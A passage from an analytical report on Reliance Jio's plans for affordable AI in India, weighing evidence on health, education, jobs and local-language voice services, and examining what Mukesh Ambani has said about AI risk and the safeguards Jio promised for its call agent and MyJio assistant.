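
India also has a large public telemedicine service. The government's Press Information Bureau says AI tools have supported 282 million remote consultations, and credits AI with a 27% reduction in bad outcomes among tuberculosis patients. Other AI tools may not do as well. In another document, the bureau says that adoption of health AI is low and that unrepresentative data can make it less accurate for some groups. The government has since created BODH, a platform where developers can test medical models against varied Indian data, according to Business Standard's *AI Impact Summit*. Good results from those tests would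 be much more persuasive than a promise of five minutes.

Even a perfect diagnosis is of limited use if nobody can treat the patient. The health ministry's *Health Dynamics of India* for 2022–23 shows that rural community health centres were short of about 80% of the specialists they were supposed to have. Cheap AI might make the shortage more obvious by sending more people to look for specialists, but it could spare many others an unnecessary journey. It could also be an improvement for people who live hours from a clinic, even if it is not as good as a doctor, because they may currently rely on an unqualified local practitioner or on nobody.

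### Education

Ambani said that once 250 million schoolchildren and 50 million students had AI teachers, "no power on earth" would match India's talent. He mentioned an assistant called JioShikshak, which is meant to adapt to each pupil and work in 22 languages, as many as India's constitution lists.

At the summit Jio demonstrated a classroom in which an electronic board sends each lesson to the pupils' e-books and an AI tutor helps them at home. The Samikhsya's *Jio-Shiksha Smart Classroom* reports that only a limited number of schools had it. Equipping every school this way would be very expensive. The Education Stack that Jio exhibited in October is more practical because it runs on devices that schools already own, but about a third of schools had no computer access in 2024–25, according to the education ministry.

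There is good evidence from India that educational software can work. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports on a lottery among 619 pupils in Delhi for places at after-school centres. The winners had lessons in small groups and used a program that set exercises at each child's actual level, often years behind the syllabus. After four and a half months, their maths scores were 0.37 standard deviations higher than the losers', enough to move an average pupil up to about the 64th percentile, and their Hindi scores were 0.23 standard deviations higher. The study could not fully separate the effect of the software from that of the human teaching.

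The closest test of a modern chatbot took place in Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot while teachers guided them. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who did not attend. This is impressive for six weeks, though part of the gain presumably came from the extra hours of study.

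Chatbots can also do harm. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary pupils in Turkey. Those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems than the control group, but scored 17% lower in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this drop, but did not raise exam scores above the control group's.

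The three experiments suggest that software helps when it sets pupils suitable exercises or works alongside a teacher, and does harm when it gives them the answers. Each lasted less than half a year, so they don't show what an AI teacher would do for 250 million Indian children over all their years of school.

For now, Jio offers most students Google's Gemini, which has a learning mode but will also write an essay on request. Jio has trained over 5,000 teachers and students in Punjab to use AI tools, according to TelecomTalk. That training might matter as much as the software if it teaches them when not to use AI.

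AI can also connect students with human teachers. *Solving India's Learning Crisis at Scale* (2026), by the government policy institute NITI Aayog, describes a service that finds a student a tutor within 60 seconds and has reached more than 285,000 students. NITI Aayog credits the service with better exam results, but this is weaker evidence than a controlled trial. Tutors must be paid for every hour they teach, so the service could never become as cheap as Ambani wants.

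### Voice and local languages

Ambani's best reply to these objections is that his plan was never only about price. Many Indians cannot read well, or cannot read English, and existing services are often designed for people who can. Manoj Mahajan, a farmer in Nagpur district who also runs a farmers' company, told The Hitavada that the voice feature had made Maharashtra's app usable for a large number of farmers.

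Jio has relevant experience with its HelloJio voice assistant, which handles over 500 million searches a month in 12 Indian languages, according to JioThings' *Start your IoT journey*. Expanding to 22 languages will be harder, since those left until last tend to have the least recorded speech and text to train on. Mistakes also matter more when a farmer is choosing a pesticide than when a viewer is looking for the cheapest film on television. Babu and Ramadugo (2026), in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, drew lessons from an Indian voice service for farmers and found that accurate speech recognition and local vocabulary were key to developing it.

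People also need a suitable phone. About 423 million Indians, including 53% of women and 32% of men, have no device that can use the internet, according to GSMA's *How Jio is improving handset affordability and access for the underserved*. The "Hey Jio" call assistant may be more important than any of the specialised products because, according to Sha, it runs in the network and works on any phone. If Jio connected it to reliable farming and health services, people could use them by making a call. They would still need to be Jio customers, and the company has not announced a price.

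### Jobs

In February, Ambani said, "We will prove that AI does not take away jobs," and that it would create "new high-skill work opportunities". In June he asked engineers to build AI that "contributes to productivity and job creation". He did not define what would count as proof, and one company would be unlikely to be able to prove the claim for a whole country.

India's software exporters are the obvious place to look for job losses from AI. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 2% of its staff, and its workforce fell from 613,069 in June to 582,163 in December, a drop of 5%. Its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills and denied that AI was the reason. Infosys, a close competitor, added about 13,000 people over the same six months. If AI were already destroying these jobs on a large scale, both companies should have shrunk. But AI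 has become much better at programming since then, so the 2025 figures are only mildly reassuring.

Call centres and other back-office firms look more vulnerable. Reuters reported in October 2025, citing the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, that the industry had added fewer than 17,000 workers in each of the previous two years, compared with 130,000 in 2022–23 and 177,000 the year before. Some of the slowdown was a reaction to the pandemic hiring boom. But LimeChat, an Indian start-up, told Reuters that its AI agents let clients handle the same number of customer queries with 80% fewer workers.

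Optimists can point to *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which found that an AI assistant made customer-support staff about 15% more productive, with the largest gains among beginners. A firm with that gain would need 15% more business to keep all its staff, which is quite achievable if its prices fall. With LimeChat's figures, it would need five times as much. Whether AI takes away call-centre jobs therefore depends a great deal on whether it assists workers or replaces them, and the technology has been moving towards replacing them.

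In its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), the government think tank NITI Aayog warned that employment in technology services could fall from between 7.5 and 8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031, which is roughly what it expects if nothing changes. It also estimated that India could create up to 4 million new jobs within five years if it acted quickly on training and research, though this figure is a target.

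Ambani's case is stronger for people who don't work in offices. About 46% of Indian workers are in agriculture, and tens of millions more run small shops or work as tradespeople. AI is unlikely to replace them soon, and it might help them earn more. But higher earnings in existing jobs are not new jobs, let alone the "high-skill" jobs that Ambani promised, and they would do little for a laid-off call-centre worker in Bangalore.

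So far, Reliance's own headcount offers little evidence of AI's effect on jobs. It fell from about 389,000 in March 2023 to 347,000 a year later, then rose to roughly 403,000 in March 2025, mainly because its retail business cut staff and then hired again. At the June 2026 meeting, Ambani said the group was creating more and more well-paid jobs, but gave no total. The largest jobs figure shareholders heard that day was 200,000, for solar power and batteries.

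They also heard that Reliance was working towards making Jamnagar the world's first "end-to-end autonomous refinery", according to the text in FinTech BizNews, and that the MyJio app would become an AI agent that could handle customers' requests. In October Jio was offering its self-managing network software to foreign operators as a way to cut their running costs through automation, Chundawat reports. These are sensible things for a company to do, and cheaper services may create work elsewhere. But even if Reliance doubled its workforce, the new jobs would replace only about a quarter of those that NITI Aayog fears will be lost.

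## What Ambani has and has not said about AI risk and safety

Apart from job losses, which he says will not happen, the AI danger Ambani talks about most is that too few people will have it. In February he asked the summit whether AI would "concentrate power in the hands of a few" or "democratise opportunity for all". In the text printed by FinTech BizNews, he contrasts a path on which everybody can afford AI with one on which it stays scarce and expensive, barriers of capital and geography keep it in rich countries, and inequality widens "between nations, within societies, and across generations".

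In his annual shareholder letter of 27 May 2026, Reliance Industries' *Chairman and Managing Director’s Statement*, Ambani wrote that the purpose of Reliance Intelligence was to ensure that the power of AI was "not concentrated, but democratised".

His remedy is access, which would solve only part of the problem he describes. A farmer with a free assistant can use AI, but has no say in who controls it or what happens to the farmer's data. Ambani's plan would also give one Indian company a great deal of power. Reliance would own the data centres as well as the country's largest mobile network, retail chain and streaming service. Its partners from the rich countries also own stakes in Jio Platforms. Before the listing, Meta held 9.98% and Google 7.73%, according to the official summary of its draft prospectus.

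Ambani has partly addressed the risk that customers who depend on one AI supplier could be overcharged. In August 2025 he told shareholders that the joint venture with Meta would bring "transparency" and "portability", and the following June his son Akash said this would let every business "own its AI journey". A company that can move its AI to another supplier is harder to overcharge. Neither man promised ordinary customers anything similar in these speeches.

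### What he says about safety

Ambani told the February summit that five "non-negotiable" principles guided Jio Intelligence. The third was "Responsibility, security, data residency and trust", which he called core guarantees and not an afterthought. He did not elaborate on any of them.

Data residency, which means keeping data on servers in India, is probably the easiest of these guarantees for an outsider to check. It gives Indian courts and regulators more control over the data, but it does not make an AI's diagnoses more accurate. It is unclear whether the guarantee covers the free Gemini plan, since Google runs that service.

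At the August 2025 shareholder meeting, Ambani mentioned AI safety once. Firstpost's *Full text* (2025) shows that the remark came directly after a message from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who said that AI systems were starting to improve themselves and that Meta wanted to bring "superintelligence" to everyone. Ambani thanked him but did not comment on self-improving AI. He said their joint venture would lower costs "while raising safety and trust", so that businesses would move from trials to full use.

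In that passage, safety is a way to win customers. A company that loses business when its AI makes mistakes has a good reason to prevent them, but the incentive is weaker when customers, like many patients and students, can't recognise the mistakes.

The other passages are more general. In August 2025 Ambani promised "India-first compliance" and "India-first governance" without naming any rules that Reliance would follow. In the May 2026 letter he wrote that great opportunity carried "great responsibility", and committed Reliance to leading the energy transition and the rise of AI responsibly. He said this meant building sustainable businesses, creating inclusive opportunities and keeping growth in line with the well-being of society and the environment. At the June meeting he asked engineers to build AI that was "trusted".

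In these four texts, Ambani does not discuss criminals misusing AI, people losing control of it, testing before release, accident reporting, or how governments should regulate it. He comes closest in February, when he says AI can bring abundance "if wisely used", which implies that people could also use it unwisely. He also says that humans are for the first time creating human-like systems that can act "autonomously", but he presents this as a marvel rather than a hazard.

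His colleagues did not fill these gaps. At the August 2025 meeting, they announced a JioHotstar feature that clones actors' and athletes' voices and matches their lip movements, so that they appear to speak the viewer's language. This could be very useful in a country with so many languages. But the same technology can make people appear to say things they never said, and the presenters did not mention getting performers' permission or labelling the result.

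### What he has told employees and students

Ambani was more specific with his employees. In December 2025 he sent them a draft "AI Manifesto", in which he called AI "the most consequential technological development in human history". Lokmat Times' *Affordable AI for every Indian* (2025) quotes him as saying that "AI augments, it does not own responsibility." He also said that trust and safety were non-negotiable.

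Under the manifesto, Reliance will build audit trails and human checks into its systems so that greater speed and autonomy don't compromise safety, according to Daily Excelsior's *Ambani unveils AI Manifesto for Reliance, targets 10x productivity boost*. These controls are for internal work such as paying suppliers, processing orders and managing staff. The second half of the manifesto, on what AI could do for India, is mainly a list of opportunities, so Ambani has promised more specific controls for Reliance's internal work than for services such as medical advice.

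The internal controls, such as having a manager approve an unusual payment, would be hard to extend to the public because no company could employ enough people to check every answer given to half a billion customers. Reliance would need other methods, such as testing the system beforehand, reviewing a sample of conversations and passing difficult cases to a human. Ambani may well intend to use such methods, but he has not described any.

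He has also warned students against relying on AI too much. In January 2025, he told graduates of a university in Gujarat, "You should definitely use ChatGPT," but added that people could progress only through their own intelligence, according to Deccan Herald's *Rely on your own intelligence, not on AI* (2025). The Week's *Rely on your own intelligence not on AI Mukesh Ambani tells students* (2025) reports that he said such tools are no substitute for critical thinking. In December 2025, he told graduates of the same university that ChatGPT could give answers but only they could ask the right questions, according to *Mukesh Ambani’s BIG Statement on ChatGPT* (2025).

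This is good advice, and the Turkish experiment with maths pupils supports it, but it leaves users to avoid the harm themselves. Between the two speeches, Jio began giving its young customers Google's AI Pro plan. A company that shares Ambani's concern could make a hint-giving mode the default for students, which would probably do more good than advice.

In 2026 Ambani joined the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of political and business leaders convened by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) names Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the head of the software company Salesforce, Marc Benioff, as its chairs. The commission aims to strengthen trust and support responsible innovation. At its first meeting, in July, members called for urgent action on trust and equitable access, according to ITU's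 *Connecting the world and beyond* (2026). Ambani's membership associates him with these aims but does not show which safety measures he favours. The commission's profile of him, *Commissioner — Mukesh Ambani*, covers his career and education but includes no statement by him.

### What Jio told investors

Jio Platforms was franker about AI in its draft prospectus of June 2026, where it warned investors that flaws in the data used to train AI models could lead to "inaccurate or biased outputs". Outlook Money's *Straight Out Of Science Fiction* (2026) connects this warning with JioBrain, the company's system for automating its network and dealing with customers.

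The company also warned about India's 2026 rules on synthetic media, which require online platforms to detect and label AI-generated content and to remove unlawful material faster. Jio could be legally liable if its media apps failed to comply. Future AI regulations could also raise its costs, rule out some uses or force it to change its systems, according to Visit in Rajasthan's *Jio IPO risk factors*, a repost of a news report on the filing.

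These warnings show that Jio Platforms knew of the risks and thought them worth telling investors about, but they are not a reliable guide to Ambani's personal opinions. A company selling shares to the public in India has to disclose its material risks, and Jio Platforms formally accepted responsibility for the document being accurate and not misleading. Ambani chairs the board that approved the draft, but lawyers and bankers usually write such passages to protect a company from being sued.

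They are also mostly warnings about harm to Jio. The company described biased outputs as a threat to its operations, its "customer experience" and its standing with regulators, because investors need to know what could cost them money. Somebody who followed bad medical advice would be more concerned about the harm to their health.

None of the ten main internal risks in the official summary is specific to AI. The first is losing telecom licences or airwaves, and cyberattacks and privacy breaches come seventh. The order is reasonable for a company that still earns most of its money from its network. Another listed risk is that Jio Platforms doesn't control how other Reliance companies use the Jio name, so it could suffer from their bad publicity. Gaurav notes in *Jio IPO* that JioHotstar is one of those companies. A scandal over a cloned voice at JioHotstar could therefore damage Jio Platforms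 too.

A few hours after the board approved this document, which lists ten internal risks at the group's most valuable new listing, Ambani told Reliance's shareholders that the group's systems for governance and risk management made it "immune to internal risks". He was speaking about the whole group and not about AI in particular, but the claim is surprising given that list.

### Safeguards for the call agent and MyJio

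The most concrete promises to customers came in the product demonstrations at the June meeting, not from Ambani. The text in FinTech BizNews describes three products that would act on a customer's behalf.

| Product | What it would do | Safeguards promised |
|---|---|---|
| "Hey Jio" call agent | Join phone calls, transcribe and summarise them, order food, book cabs | Joins only with the user's consent |
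| MyJio assistant | Choose plans, activate SIM cards, send alerts | Consent, a log of every action, confirmation of any payment |
| Jio TeleFrame | Run household agents that know a family and its routines | Acts with permission |

Confirming payments is a simple way to stop a misheard request from costing money. Jio promised it only for MyJio, but the call agent would also be able to place orders. A log is useful if customers can read it and use it to dispute a mistake, but Jio did not say whether they could.

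Consent is more complicated on a phone call because it involves at least two people. The agent can identify up to ten speakers, transcribe every word and send everyone a summary afterwards. The presenters said it would join "only with your consent", but did not specify whether everyone else on the call must agree. Since the agent needs no app, a system in Jio's network presumably has to monitor calls for the words "Hey Jio" before anyone has invited the agent to join. That system could be very limited and store nothing, but a company that carries 20 billion minutes of calls a day should explain how it works.

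Actions other than payments can also be risky. MyJio would complete identity checks and activate an electronic SIM within minutes, and a fraudster who got it to do so could take over someone's phone number and receive their bank's security codes. The presenters also said that a true companion "shouldn't wait to be asked", which is hard to reconcile with acting only with consent. Jio could resolve this by letting the assistant make suggestions unprompted but requiring the user's approval before it acts.

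A failure could affect many people, though fewer than the June speech implied. Jio told shareholders that MyJio had over 600 million users, but according to Gaurav, the prospectus lists an average of 215.9 million monthly active users.

Akash promised only that the health, farming and education services would be easy to use, affordable and "trusted to rely on". More detail may come when they launch.

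### Possible reasons for his reticence

Ambani's speeches can't show what he thinks in private, and he may have ordinary reasons for saying little about safety in public. For example, Reliance mostly distributes models made by others. Google and Meta decide how to train Gemini and Llama, and they can better test whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or might escape human control. It would be odd to expect the same research from Reliance as from Google.

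But Reliance decides where to use the models and what to let them do. This matters especially with Llama, which companies can run on their own servers. Google can correct a fault in Gemini for all its users at once, but if Reliance hosts a version of Llama, it has to find the fault and install the correction itself. Ambani also told the summit that he hoped to produce breakthroughs in "foundation models", the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. If Reliance succeeds, it will take on the developer's responsibilities too.

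Another likely reason is that shareholder meetings and national summits are promotional events, where few chairmen list what could go wrong. This explains a good deal, but Ambani does discuss external dangers at such events. In June he spoke about Covid, wars, disrupted energy markets and broken supply chains before presenting his plans.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who also had much to promote at the February summit, likened AI to nuclear power. THISDAY's *ITU Moves to Democratise Artificial Intelligence for Global Inclusivity* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI becomes "a disruption" if directionless and "a solution" if it finds the right direction. Modi treated AI itself as potentially harmful, while Ambani, on the same stage, worried mainly that people would not get enough of it. Modi's remarks are hardly a safety policy, and a prime minister is expected to speak about public dangers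 more than a businessman is.

Ambani's best defence is that exclusion from AI is the more immediate harm for much of the world. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the ITU, said at the summit, "We cannot let the digital divide become the AI divide." About 2.2 billion people are still offline. A family with no doctor within reach is worse off while it waits for a fairly good AI medical assistant, and people debating safety in rich countries can easily overlook this.

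This is a strong argument for extending access but a weak reason to say little about safety, because the people Ambani most wants to reach are often the least able to check an answer. Someone who can't read can't easily compare a spoken recommendation with the label on a medicine bottle. Most of the missing safeguards would also cost little compared with a data centre. Reliance could publish test results in each language and give customers a number to call when something goes wrong without making the service noticeably more expensive.

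At Jio's size, even a low error rate would produce many mistakes. If 1% of its more than 500 million customers asked a health question each day, and one answer in a thousand was dangerously wrong, Jio would give over 5,000 dangerous answers a day. The true rate could be ten times lower or higher, and the service might still do more good than harm. Reliance would be the first to see the evidence in its own records, and Ambani has not said whether the company would publish it.
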